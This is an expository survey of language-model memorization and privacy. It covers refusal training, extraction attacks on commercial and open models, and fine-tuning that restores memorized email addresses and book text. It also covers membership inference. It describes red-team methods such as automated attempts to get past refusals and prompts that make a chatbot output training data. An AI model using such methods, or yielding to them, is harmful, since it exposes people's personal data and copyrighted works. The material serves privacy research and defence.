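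A correct guess still discloses the person's address. Deleting the record from the training data would not prevent this, because the model can derive the address without the record. Refusal training has an advantage over deletion here, since a refusal could prevent the disclosure.

### Why refusal training leaves records in place

Refusal training happens after the model has memorized a record, and it has no step that locates or deletes that record. The example refusals and preference judgments it uses do not identify which parameters help the model recall a particular phone number.

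To locate memorized text in models' weights, Eichin and colleagues started with passages they already knew the models had memorized. They used versions of each model saved during pretraining to estimate how much each parameter contributed to lowering the loss on those passages. The contributions were spread across the model, but the lower layers contributed most. Setting a tiny fraction of the parameters to zero largely stopped the models from reproducing the passages, with little change in loss on comparison text. The effects on the models' other predictions remain unclear, and the researchers tested only Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

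Refusal training may still weaken a record by accident, as reinforcement learning did with some of the memorized code in the experiment by Pappu and colleagues, but a refusal does not show whether this has happened. Even a wrong answer would be weak evidence of it, because a short question gives the model much less context than the page where the number originally appeared. A better test would supply the text that preceded the number in the training data and measure the probability the model assigns to the digits.

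## Extracting training data from models trained to refuse

Outsiders can rarely run that test on a commercial chatbot because the company keeps its training data secret, usually hides the token probabilities, and has trained the model to answer messages instead of continuing a passage. They can still attempt extraction, and if they succeed, the data remained in the weights after refusal training. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, as an early version of ChatGPT showed.

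### ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in the same way as the open models, by prompting it with short snippets of web text. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, only 0.02 percent were part of a 50-token run copied from known web text. The figure was at least 0.85 percent for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. ChatGPT appeared to be about 50 times more private than earlier models, though that comparison fits the larger models best. OPT 1.3B, a small Meta model, had a rate of 0.031 percent.

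The researchers then found an unusual kind of request that gpt-3.5-turbo would follow for a while before it began producing text unlike a chatbot's. Much of this text was nonsense, but some of it was copied from the pretraining data. Training data appeared 150 times more often than in the ordinary test and about three times more often than in the sibling model's output. For about $200, the researchers recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest more than 4,000 characters. More than 93 percent of the passages came up only once, which suggests that many others remained to be found.

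The researchers did not have OpenAI's training data, so they combined four public training datasets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched it for runs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched the model's outputs. This method undercounts matches. In a sample of 494 outputs, it found 70 that matched existing text, while a manual Google search found 150.

The researchers examined 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9 percent contained memorized personal information, such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8 percent contained genuine details. But the attacker could not control whose details appeared, so the attack was better suited to collecting addresses in bulk than to finding information about one person.

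An ordinary privacy check could have badly misjudged this model. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It completed the next 50 tokens correctly in 3.5 percent of cases, although it had already produced all of these passages under attack. The sibling model did so in 75 percent of cases. Both models had evidently memorized the same passages in pretraining, and training gpt-3.5-turbo as a chatbot had hidden most of them without erasing them.

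Refusal training only partly explains the low rate in ordinary use. Chat training also teaches a model to reply to a message instead of continuing it. In one of the researchers' examples, gpt-3.5-turbo did not refuse but repeated the snippet and asked how it could help. The tests do not separate this effect from that of refusal training.

The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, reported it to OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing. Of the commercial models they had tested, only gpt-3.5-turbo had the flaw, which OpenAI has since patched. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* that the attack recovered 27,171 passages at a cost of less than one cent each. They also tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which stopped performing the task in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts. Only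 0.35 percent of the tokens in those outputs were training data, and the researchers traced them to 23 documents at a total cost of $113, or about $5 per document. The attack did not work on GPT-4, but a second attack, which involved training the model further, did.

Cooper argues that cost is an important part of any claim about extraction because it determines who could carry out the attack. These prices are for extracting whatever passages happen to appear, so they do not show what it would cost to obtain a particular person's phone number.

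### Books from four commercial models

In a later study, *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 specific books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue. If the model refused, they used software to make as many as 10,000 varied attempts to get past the refusal. Once a model produced roughly the right text, they kept asking it to continue without supplying any further text from the book.

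They measured success by near-verbatim recall. Software finds the stretches of words that the output and the book share in the same order, joins stretches separated by only a few words, and discards any result shorter than 100 words. The measure is then

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

where m is the number of matching words that remain and |B| is the number of words in the book. Suppose an 80,000-word novel shares one passage of 3,000 words with the output, another of 200 words, and dozens of ten-word phrases. The short phrases do not count, so m is 3,200 and the recall is 4 percent. The 100-word minimum makes it very unlikely that coincidences inflate the score.

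The table gives the results of Ahmed and colleagues for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Attempts to get past refusal | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
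| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request, so their results provide little evidence about refusal. Claude is the clearest case of a model refusing to provide text it had memorized. It declined at first, but after the refusal failed once, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. To check whether it had memorized more of the book than the 4 percent already recovered, the researchers started again from the first sentence of each chapter. They also retried after refusals, because GPT-4.1 sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier. This recovered more text, although it also gave the model more of the book to work from. The 4 percent figure therefore partly reflects where the refusal occurred.

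These results do not rank the four models, because the researchers adjusted the procedure for each one and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. Most experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized heavily. A typical book would probably yield less. The procedure recovered nothing of *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books, from any model. It also recovered nothing of an additional novel published after the models' training data ended, which supports the view that it detects memorization rather than skilled guessing.

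The researchers notified the four companies in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models date from 2025, so the percentages do not describe models released in 2026.

### From books to personal data

A famous novel is easier to extract than most personal details. It appears many times in training data, both whole and in quotations, while a private email address may appear once or twice. Each page a model reproduces also gives it more context for the next page, whereas a ten-digit phone number provides little such context. In these respects, the results for books overstate the risk to personal data.

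But near-verbatim recall could also miss a serious leak. An email signature with someone's name, employer and phone number might be 30 words long, too short for the measure to count. Even 4 percent recall can disclose a lot when the text is personal, since 3,200 words could hold hundreds of addresses. Companies may also train their models to handle requests for copyrighted text differently from requests for private information, so a model's refusals in one area are weak evidence about the other.

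*On the Privacy of LLMs* reports a test of GPT-J-6B, an older open model without chat training. After 5,000 prompts that named no one, the outputs contained an average of 374 different email addresses that also appear in the Enron emails in the model's training data.

A short match may be a guess, so short details need a different check from books. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing passages from the training data with similar passages that the model cannot have seen, such as ones written after its training. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages. It correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.5 percent of the passages in its training data, but also for about 1.8 percent of the unseen ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore result from predictable text.

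The same comparison can test a single passage. Each passage gets a score, typically the probability that the model produces it, and the tester calculates

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of unseen passages. If a phone number scores higher than all of 99 unseen numbers, p is 0.01. A tester who claims memorization only at that level will be wrong about at most 1 percent of numbers that the model never saw. This holds only if the unseen numbers are truly comparable, with the same format and similar surrounding text. The invented employees in Zhang and Mireshghallah's Enron test served as a simple version of this comparison.

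### Stronger attacks on open chat models

Researchers can examine openly released chat models more closely than commercial ones. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) attacked three chat versions of Meta's Llama and counted how many of 500 outputs contained at least 50 tokens copied exactly from public training collections. Earlier attacks that used only prompts succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of cases, and one that first retrained the model succeeded in at most 1.4 percent.

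When prompted with short Wikipedia snippets, Llama 2 70B produced copied text in 8.6 percent of cases before chat training and in none afterwards. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole (2026)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o also copied little, reproducing at most 26 words in a row from any of 81 books before the researchers trained it further. This finding does not rely on the coverage measure that Cooper disputes. Someone who uses a chatbot normally is unlikely to receive a long passage of training data.

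Ko and colleagues then developed a stronger attack. They had noticed that models tend to become very uncertain about the next token shortly before they output memorized text. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵤ log pᵤ

where pᵤ is the probability of token u and the sum covers every token the model could choose. H is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The attack first weakens the chat behavior through some further training, then uses software to find inputs that keep the entropy high. It extracted exact matches in 2.8 to 6.0 percent of cases, depending on the model.

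The success rate for Llama 3 70B rose to 18.8 percent when the researchers allowed up to ten wrong tokens in 50. That tolerance makes sense for an essay, but ten wrong tokens could include every digit of a phone number, so the exact-match rate is the better measure for personal data. The attack requires access to the weights, which users of closed commercial models do not have. Chat training still offered some protection. The exact-match rate was 3.0 percent for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 22.2 percent for the version without chat training, even though only the chat version had undergone the extra training meant to weaken that protection.

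### What a failed attack can rule out

An attack that fails in 500 attempts may still work occasionally. If it succeeded 0.6 percent of the time, 500 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in 20 (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). Someone who used the same attack a million times could then obtain about 6,000 outputs containing training data. Further testing can lower this upper limit on the success rate, but only for the attack being tested. The 50 million tokens from the ordinary test of gpt-3.5-turbo gave a precise estimate of how rarely that test extracted training data, but no indication that a different attack would do so 150 times more often.

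Cooper and colleagues also point out that failing to extract a passage does not show that the model hasn't memorized it. For some books, they found that a 50-token passage with a probability of only about 10⁻²¹ in Llama 3.1 70B could count as memorized, because comparable unseen text was even less probable. Extracting such a passage by repeating the prompt would take more than 30,000 years on average, even at a billion attempts per second.

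They therefore call a passage extractable only if there is valid evidence that the model memorized it and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. This distinction makes sense for data protection, since a memorized address does less harm if nobody can obtain it. But the probability depends on the prompt, so a passage that can't be obtained with one prompt may be easy to obtain with another, as happened with the passages that gpt-3.5-turbo failed to complete.

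### Data from the later stages of training

The attacks described so far mostly recovered pretraining data, but models can also memorize the examples that developers use to turn them into assistants. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested this with OLMo 2 13B, whose developers publish its training data. They generated a million outputs and compared them with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning. They found almost no copying when they compared the texts character by character, but at least ten times as much when they compared them by meaning. For instance, one output repeated a math question and its solution but changed some of the wrong answer choices.

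Similarity of meaning is a poor test for leaks of personal data. A model that reproduces the complaint in a support ticket but changes the customer's name and number has not disclosed who complained. However, Barbero and colleagues also found exact copies. The model Open-Reasoner-Zero repeated a question from its reinforcement learning word for word. Some questions became about a million times more probable during that training. This surprised the researchers because reinforcement learning rewards good answers, not the repetition of questions, and they do not know what causes it.

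The attack requires control over the hidden formatting of a conversation. People who download a model have this control, but users of a commercial chatbot normally do not. The examples were mostly math problems and general instructions, so the study does not measure the risk to personal data. It still suggests that developers should use invented people in their refusal examples. If an example contains a real person's name and address, the training meant to protect that information could cause the model to memorize it.

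*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling (2026)* provides more direct evidence on personal data. It examines models that can fill in gaps anywhere in a text. The researchers assumed that an attacker had a copy of the training emails with the personal details blacked out, perhaps because a court had ordered their release. After fine-tuning on Enron emails, LLaDA-8B correctly filled in 40.5 percent of the missing email addresses, up from 1.4 percent. For phone numbers, the rate rose from 0.3 to 28.9 percent.

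Counting near misses added 6.8 percentage points for email addresses and 12.4 for phone numbers. A near miss can still help an attacker, since a ten-digit number with one wrong digit leaves only 90 alternatives to try. Few attackers would have a redacted copy of the training data, so these rates are close to a worst case. But if a hospital fine-tuned such a model on patient letters and later published redacted versions of them, outsiders could use those versions to recover the removed details.

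## How later training can bring memorized data back

Some extraction attacks on chat models worked only after the attacker had trained the model further. Developers and customers also train released models further for ordinary reasons, and this can unintentionally make memorized personal data easier to obtain. Tests before release cover only the model's weights at that time, and later training changes them.

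### Who changes a model after its release tests

Developers often train a model further when they update a product. A company can also replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so a privacy test of the old version may not apply to the new one.

Customers can also change a commercial model through fine-tuning services from OpenAI and Google, which let a business train its own version, for example to write in the company's style. The business never receives the weights, and the public chatbot stays the same. But the customized version starts with everything the original memorized, including details about people with no connection to the business.

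Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it on their own computers. The developer cannot test the result or withdraw it.

Further training can increase leakage by making the model refuse less often. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite earlier research in which training on even ordinary instruction data measurably weakened safety training. Further training can also make the memorized answer more likely when the model does answer. In the earlier example, the model refused 99 percent of requests and gave the true address in 60 percent of its other answers, so it leaked the address 0.6 percent of the time. If the refusal rate fell to 90 percent, leakage would rise to 6 percent. If the refusal rate stayed at 99 percent but the true address made up 90 percent of the other answers, leakage would rise to 0.9 percent.

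A company that monitors only refusals would notice the first change but miss the second. The second change does little harm in this example because the model rarely answers, but it matters much more for a model that seldom refuses, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 in the Enron test.

### Trivia questions and Enron addresses

Zhang and Mireshghallah gave their three models further reinforcement learning on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. An answer scored 1 if it contained the correct fact, 0 if it was empty, and 0.1 otherwise. The training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

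They then asked again for the 200 real addresses, a set that leaves out those with the most easily guessed patterns. In a separate test, they asked each model to list any Enron addresses it knew, without supplying a name.

| Model | Refusal rate, before and after | Correct addresses out of 200, before and after | Real addresses listed without a name, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.33% → 81.20% | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 |
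| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.88% → 7.30% | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.78% → 8.78% | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 |

After the training, DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 37.0 percent of the addresses, up from 15.5 percent, while its refusal rate did not change. Qwen3-8B refused somewhat less often, but this explains little of its increase in correct addresses. The share of requests it did not refuse rose by about a third, from 13.7 to 18.8 percent, while the number of correct addresses rose tenfold.

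Refusals held up surprisingly well. On the trivia questions, a refusal and a wrong guess both scored 0.1, so guessing never scored worse than refusing. The models evidently learned to recall facts better without becoming much more willing to answer requests for addresses.

The models could also have produced more correct addresses by producing more addresses of every kind. When DeepSeek-V3.1 listed addresses freely, it gave 61 before the training and 101 afterwards. The number of false addresses rose from 11 to 18, while the share of real ones stayed nearly the same, at 82.0 percent before and 82.2 percent afterwards.

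The 100 invented employees provide only limited evidence that Qwen3-8B recalled the real addresses rather than guessing them. The model produced none of the invented addresses at any point in training, so it was not matching random strings by luck. But those addresses combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which makes them very hard to guess. Some of the real addresses may follow less common company patterns that the researchers did not exclude, and a model that got better at applying those patterns would produce more real addresses without recalling them. Invented addresses in the same formats as the real ones would have been a better test.

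The training data also resembled the test more than the description "benign facts" suggests. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the questions as free of personal information, yet their example asks for a named person's birthday. To answer it, the model must recall a detail about a person from a name, as it must when asked for someone's email address. Questions about chemistry or geography might have had a smaller effect. This is worth testing because developers often use this kind of training to improve reasoning in mathematics and code.

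The mathematical account of refusal training does not predict this result, because it treats each request separately and none of the training questions asked for an Enron address. In practice, training that helps a model recall one kind of fact can help it recall another.

The study covers one collection of English emails and one type of personal data, and counts only exact matches. The largest model had the largest increase in correct addresses, but the three models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause. The researchers reported each model's results from the point in training when it recalled the most addresses, which makes the increases look somewhat larger than they would at a point chosen in advance. This choice is unlikely to account for the 43 additional addresses from DeepSeek-V3.1.

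### A matched model that never saw the addresses

The best way to distinguish recall from guessing would be to repeat the experiment on a copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 that was never trained on the Enron emails. No such copy exists, and pretraining one would be extremely expensive. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with small models by controlling which addresses the models learned.

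Researchers tested six models with about 0.1 billion to 4 billion parameters. The models first learned email addresses from the Enron collection and then trained on Wikipedia text, after which they recalled fewer of the addresses. The researchers next fine-tuned each model on names and addresses it had generated itself, without giving it any real private records. Each model then produced 6 to 21 more of the 100 test addresses than before. GPT-2 Medium gained the most, going from 42 to 63.

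In a stricter test on two of the models, the new training examples named none of the people whose addresses the models had learned and contained none of the correct test addresses. Recall still rose by about 15 percentage points in one model and 14 in the other, so the models had not simply copied the answers from those examples.

The models might instead have learned how Enron addresses are usually formed. To check this, the researchers took the weight changes they had made to GPT-2 Medium and applied them to a matched model that had never been trained on the 100 test addresses. That model got 13 right both before and after the changes. If the changes had taught a general rule for building addresses from names, its score should have risen too, so GPT-2 Medium's 21-point gain depended on its earlier training on the addresses.

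The matched model also shows how many addresses a model can get right without having seen them. Some of the 42 addresses that GPT-2 Medium produced at the start were probably guesses too, so the gain is better evidence of memorization than either total.

This control is imperfect because the researchers developed the weight changes for the model that had seen the addresses, and such changes may work less well in a model with slightly different weights. Fine-tuning the matched model separately, on examples it had generated itself, would have answered this objection. The result is still the clearest evidence available that later training can restore a model's recall of addresses it saw earlier.

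Recovery was much weaker when the researchers paired names with answers at random, so that the answer could not be guessed from the name. The method may therefore recover far fewer phone numbers than email addresses, which often contain part of the owner's name.

The same training also recovered almost nothing after unlearning, which is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. It raised recall only from 71.0 to 71.3 percent after a moderate form of unlearning, and left it at 32.0 percent after a stronger form. In both cases the model could still produce many of the addresses, so unlearning had made them harder to recover but had not removed them all. Li and colleagues do not claim that unlearning resists every kind of later training, and they cite other research in which fine-tuning reversed it.

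These models had stopped producing the addresses because they were trained on unrelated text, not because they were trained to refuse. The experiment shows that a model's failure to produce an address can be temporary, but it does not measure how easily training can undo a refusal.

### Books after fine-tuning, and a disputed measure

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes experiments on three models that had learned not to reproduce books, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers fine-tuned the models to write a passage from a summary of its plot, which is a plausible task for a writing assistant. In one experiment, all the training examples came from Haruki Murakami's novels. The researchers then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books by 32 other authors.

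Before this training, the longest passage GPT-4o copied from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* was 18 words. Afterwards, the longest was 425 words, and the model copied 551 separate passages of more than 20 words. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect. Cooper notes that when the training examples were computer-written stories, GPT-4o's longest copied passage stayed at 18 words.

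The researchers suggest that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data, so training on them again may help a model reproduce other text it learned in pretraining. Cooper proposes that training on literary prose might instead make a model better at turning a detailed summary into wording like that of a real book. That could produce many short matches, but it does not credibly explain a 425-word copy.

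The dispute is mainly about the claim that the models reproduced up to 85–90 percent of a book. Cooper objects that this figure relies on five-word matches, that the summaries may help the models, and that there was no test on books the models had never seen.

Training GPT-4o on computer-written stories raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 percent, although its longest copied passage did not grow. The conference version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* described the results of this training as "near-zero extraction". Cooper points out that the paper cannot treat 19.4 percent as almost nothing in the control experiment and as a fifth of a book in the main results.

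Another objection is cost, which affects whether anyone would use the method to avoid buying a book. The researchers generated text about 100 times the length of each book, and Cooper estimates that this cost at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or roughly $140 per book. The user also needs a copy of the book to write the summaries and to put the copied fragments in order. These are strong objections to the claim that the outputs could replace the book, but they are weaker for personal data, because someone who wants a phone number needs only one short fragment.

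Apart from the long copied passages, Cooper accepts the general point that fine-tuning can reveal text a model had already memorized. Cooper describes an earlier experiment in which the researcher Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles.

A revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* does not cite Cooper's critique, but it adds three analyses relevant to it. The first groups the matches by length. In the experiments with Murakami's novels, 76.6 percent of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 percent from runs of 50 or more. Average coverage was 48.5 percent, so the long runs made up roughly 3 percent of a typical book, which largely supports the objection to the headline figure. The share was much higher in some extreme cases, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where long runs from GPT-4o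 covered 68.9 percent of the book.

The second analysis compares text that a model wrote for one book with an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11.1 percent, which shows how much common phrases can contribute. This comparison cannot measure how much the summaries helped, because a summary of one book does not supply the characters and events of another.

For the third, the researchers checked whether summaries that shared more with the original passage led to longer copies, and found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the long copies, but it does little to show whether they explain the short matches that make up most of the coverage. The revised version still reports the 85–90 percent figure, but no longer describes the result for computer-written stories as near-zero.

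The revised version also compares three stages of one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Before chat training, the model reproduced up to 2,680 words in a row, and its coverage of one book reached 92.0 percent. After chat training, coverage of the tested books was between 10.5 and 24.5 percent, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent. The short matches inflate all these percentages, and fine-tuning also gave the model practice at the test task. Even so, the large rise on the same measure and the long copies from other models suggest that chat training had hidden much of the text without removing it.

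Fine-tuning did not defeat every protection. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had stopped because the text came from a particular book. The check behind this notice runs outside the model, so further training does not remove it. Such a check can protect personal data only if the company can recognize the data, and someone who retrains an open model can leave the check out.

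Coverage was also higher for popular books, with a correlation of 0.70 between coverage and a book's number of ratings on Goodreads. This suggests that text repeated widely online is more exposed. Most people's contact details are far less widely copied than *Coraline*, so the results for books are a poor guide to how many addresses fine-tuning could recover. The Enron experiment gives better evidence, though it covers only one company.

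### What a release test would miss

Before releasing an update, a company might check that the model is still capable and still refuses the requests it should. Zhang and Mireshghallah ran both kinds of test. They measured capability with 60 multiple-choice questions on geography, history and biology. Qwen3-8B's score stayed between 78 and 89 percent during training, with no lasting decline. A test this small could miss a drop of several points, but even a larger one would not check whether the model reveals personal data.

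The refusal test would not have detected the change in DeepSeek-V3.1, because the model's refusal rate stayed the same while it disclosed the addresses of more than twice as many people. To detect such a change, a company has to count correct disclosures. It needs a confidential list of personal details that are likely to be in the training data, along with comparable details that are not, and it has to repeat the test after every update.

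Testing the released version also cannot show what will happen when other people train it. Li and colleagues recommend testing what a model reveals both before and after customization. A developer can fine-tune trial copies on the kinds of data customers are likely to use, then count the disclosures again. Developers of open models need to do this before release, because they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

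## Finding out whether a record was in the training data

A test that counts disclosures measures only what a model reveals when someone asks. Membership inference means working out from a model's behavior whether a particular record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record, so the model does not need to disclose it.

Suppose a clinic that treats only HIV fine-tunes a model on its patients' files. An employee once gave their employer a medical summary that doesn't mention HIV. If the employer can tell that this summary was in the clinic's training data, the employer learns that the employee is a patient there and so has HIV, even if the model outputs nothing about the employee.

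Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, trace membership inference to 2008 research on genomic privacy. How much membership reveals depends on the dataset. Being in an HIV clinic's files reveals a lot about a person, but having a public web page in a general web collection reveals very little. Membership tests also have legitimate uses, such as checking whether a company trained on a writer's books or whether unlearning worked.

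### How the test works

A model usually predicts text it trained on better than similar text it has not seen. The simplest attack computes the model's average loss on the record and classifies the record as training data if the loss is low. This produces many errors. A standard appointment letter has a low loss even if the model never saw it, while a letter full of rare drug names may have a high loss even if the model trained on it.

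A stronger attack compares the model with others. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one called the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker collects a large pool of similar records and trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of the models have trained on any given record. The attacker then measures the loss on that record in every reference model. This gives one range of losses for models that trained on the record and another for models that did not. Finally, the attacker measures the loss in the target model and calculates

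Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the loss on the employee's summary averages 2.6 in the models trained with it and 3.0 in the models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the losses follow bell curves and the clinic's model has a loss of 2.6, that loss is about 7.4 times as likely if the summary was in the training data than if it wasn't, so Λ is about 7.4. The attacker calls the record a member if Λ is above a chosen threshold.

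### What a positive result means

The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Lowering the score threshold raises both. Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

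An attack with a poor AUC can still be dangerous if it identifies a few training records with near certainty, so researchers also report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1 percent.

Even then, the meaning of a positive result depends on how many candidates are members. Suppose someone runs an attack on 10,000 people, with a true positive rate of 5 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent.

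| | Half are members | 1 percent are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,000 | 100 |
| Members the attack flags | 250 | 5 |
| Non-members the attack flags | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 5% |

In symbols, if π is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flags that are right is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. An employer who tests an entire workforce is probably closer to the right-hand column, where 99 of the 104 people flagged are not patients. They could still suffer for it if the employer trusts the test. For the five real patients, the employer's estimate has risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent, which is a leak but far from proof.

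### How well the attacks work

Many published success rates are too high because of flawed test sets. A fair test needs members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, instead takes Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a program that only counted words identified 94.7 percent of the members at a 5 percent false positive rate. The program far outperformed the best attack proposed with WikiMIA, even though it had no access to any language model and could only have been detecting differences between older and newer articles.

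Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by comparing passages a model had already been trained on partway through training with passages it would be trained on later. Because developers shuffle training data, both sets come from the same mix. The researchers ran six published attacks on partly trained Pythia models. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above chance. Given the margins of error, the attacks could have had a slight advantage over chance, but not a useful one.

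Attacks do somewhat better on larger models and other kinds of data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, after matching members and non-members by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best average AUC was 0.68. Zlib, one of the simplest attacks, was among those that reached it. It compares the model's loss on a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink that text. Zlib's AUC averaged 0.59 on pretraining data and 0.78 on data from a middle stage of training, mainly because curated math problems are much easier to detect than other text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

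The attacks that Wang and colleagues tested train no reference models, so they might have failed because they were weak rather than because the models were safe. Hayes and colleagues examined this by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They attacked each target with 128 reference models. When they trained the targets in a typical way, with one pass through a recommended amount of data, the attack clearly beat chance on some models, but its highest AUC was only 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, the AUC was 0.553.

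Of the 1,000 records that the attack scored highest in one model, 713 were members, meaning they had been in the training data. Half of the candidates in this experiment were members. If only 1 percent had been, an attack that performed equally well would have been right for about 2 percent of the records it flagged. For many members, the prediction was also close to a coin flip and could change when the researchers retrained the models with the data in a different order.

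These results make membership inference a weak threat to most people whose data is in a large pretraining collection, particularly since few attackers could afford to train 128 large reference models. The threat can be greater for a clinic's model, because developers often fine-tune with several passes through a small dataset, and repeated passes make the attack stronger. In one model that Hayes and colleagues trained, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Reference models also cost much less to train when the dataset is small.

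Attacks on fine-tuned models can do well without training any reference models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares the fine-tuned model only with the original model from before fine-tuning. The attack concentrates on tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong, because both models predict the easy ones well. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it identified 66.3 percent of members at a 1 percent false positive rate, compared with 17.5 percent for an earlier attack. At that false positive rate, even if only 1 percent of candidates were members, about 40 percent of the records it flagged would be members.

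Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, observe that a model has little left to learn from a record it has already trained on. They place chosen text in front of the record to imitate further training, then estimate how much the model's predictions could still improve. Their method beat earlier attacks, especially at low false positive rates.

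Flawed test sets can affect research on fine-tuning too. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, report large gains for an attack that slightly changes the model's weights and measures how its internal state shifts. But their non-members were questions about events after the model's pretraining or questions paired with wrong answers. A model may respond differently to false or unfamiliar statements regardless of what it saw in fine-tuning. The GPT-2 result is more persuasive, but it comes from a small, old model and uses Wikipedia articles rather than patient files. A clinic would have to test its own model to know the risk.

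### What refusals and hidden probabilities change

Refusal training does not address this kind of attack because the attacker never asks for a secret. An attacker with access to token probabilities submits the employee's summary and reads the probability the model assigns to each token. The model computes those probabilities whether or not it would refuse a question about the employee. Refusal training is not designed to make them similar for records that were in the training data and records that were not.

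Refusal training also adds data that an attacker can test for. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the Zlib test had an average AUC of 0.67 on data from the final stages of training, which include supervised fine-tuning and preference training. This is another reason for developers to use invented people in their refusal examples.

Many commercial chatbots return only text, so an attacker cannot read the model's word probabilities directly but can still estimate them by asking repeatedly. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) gave commercial models the beginning of a passage, asked for the next word ten times, and counted how often the answer matched the real word or came close in meaning. They did this for every word, then repeated the process with examples of training text in front of the passage, and again with examples of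 unseen text, because these additions affect the estimates differently depending on whether the passage was in the training data. A 32-word passage would take about 960 requests, so hiding the probabilities makes the attack slower and more expensive.

The AUC was 0.66 for Claude-4.5-Haiku, 0.78 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.91 for GPT-5-Chat. These figures probably overstate the risk, since the passages came from WikiMIA-25, a newer test set in the WikiMIA family. On the original WikiMIA, adding examples of training text and unseen text raised the method's AUC against one Pythia model from 0.55–0.62 to about 0.85. If the training examples are old articles and the unseen ones are new, the method may partly detect an article's age. When Niu and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia examples with correctly labeled ones from the code-sharing site GitHub, the AUC fell to 0.57, which fits this explanation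 but does not prove it.

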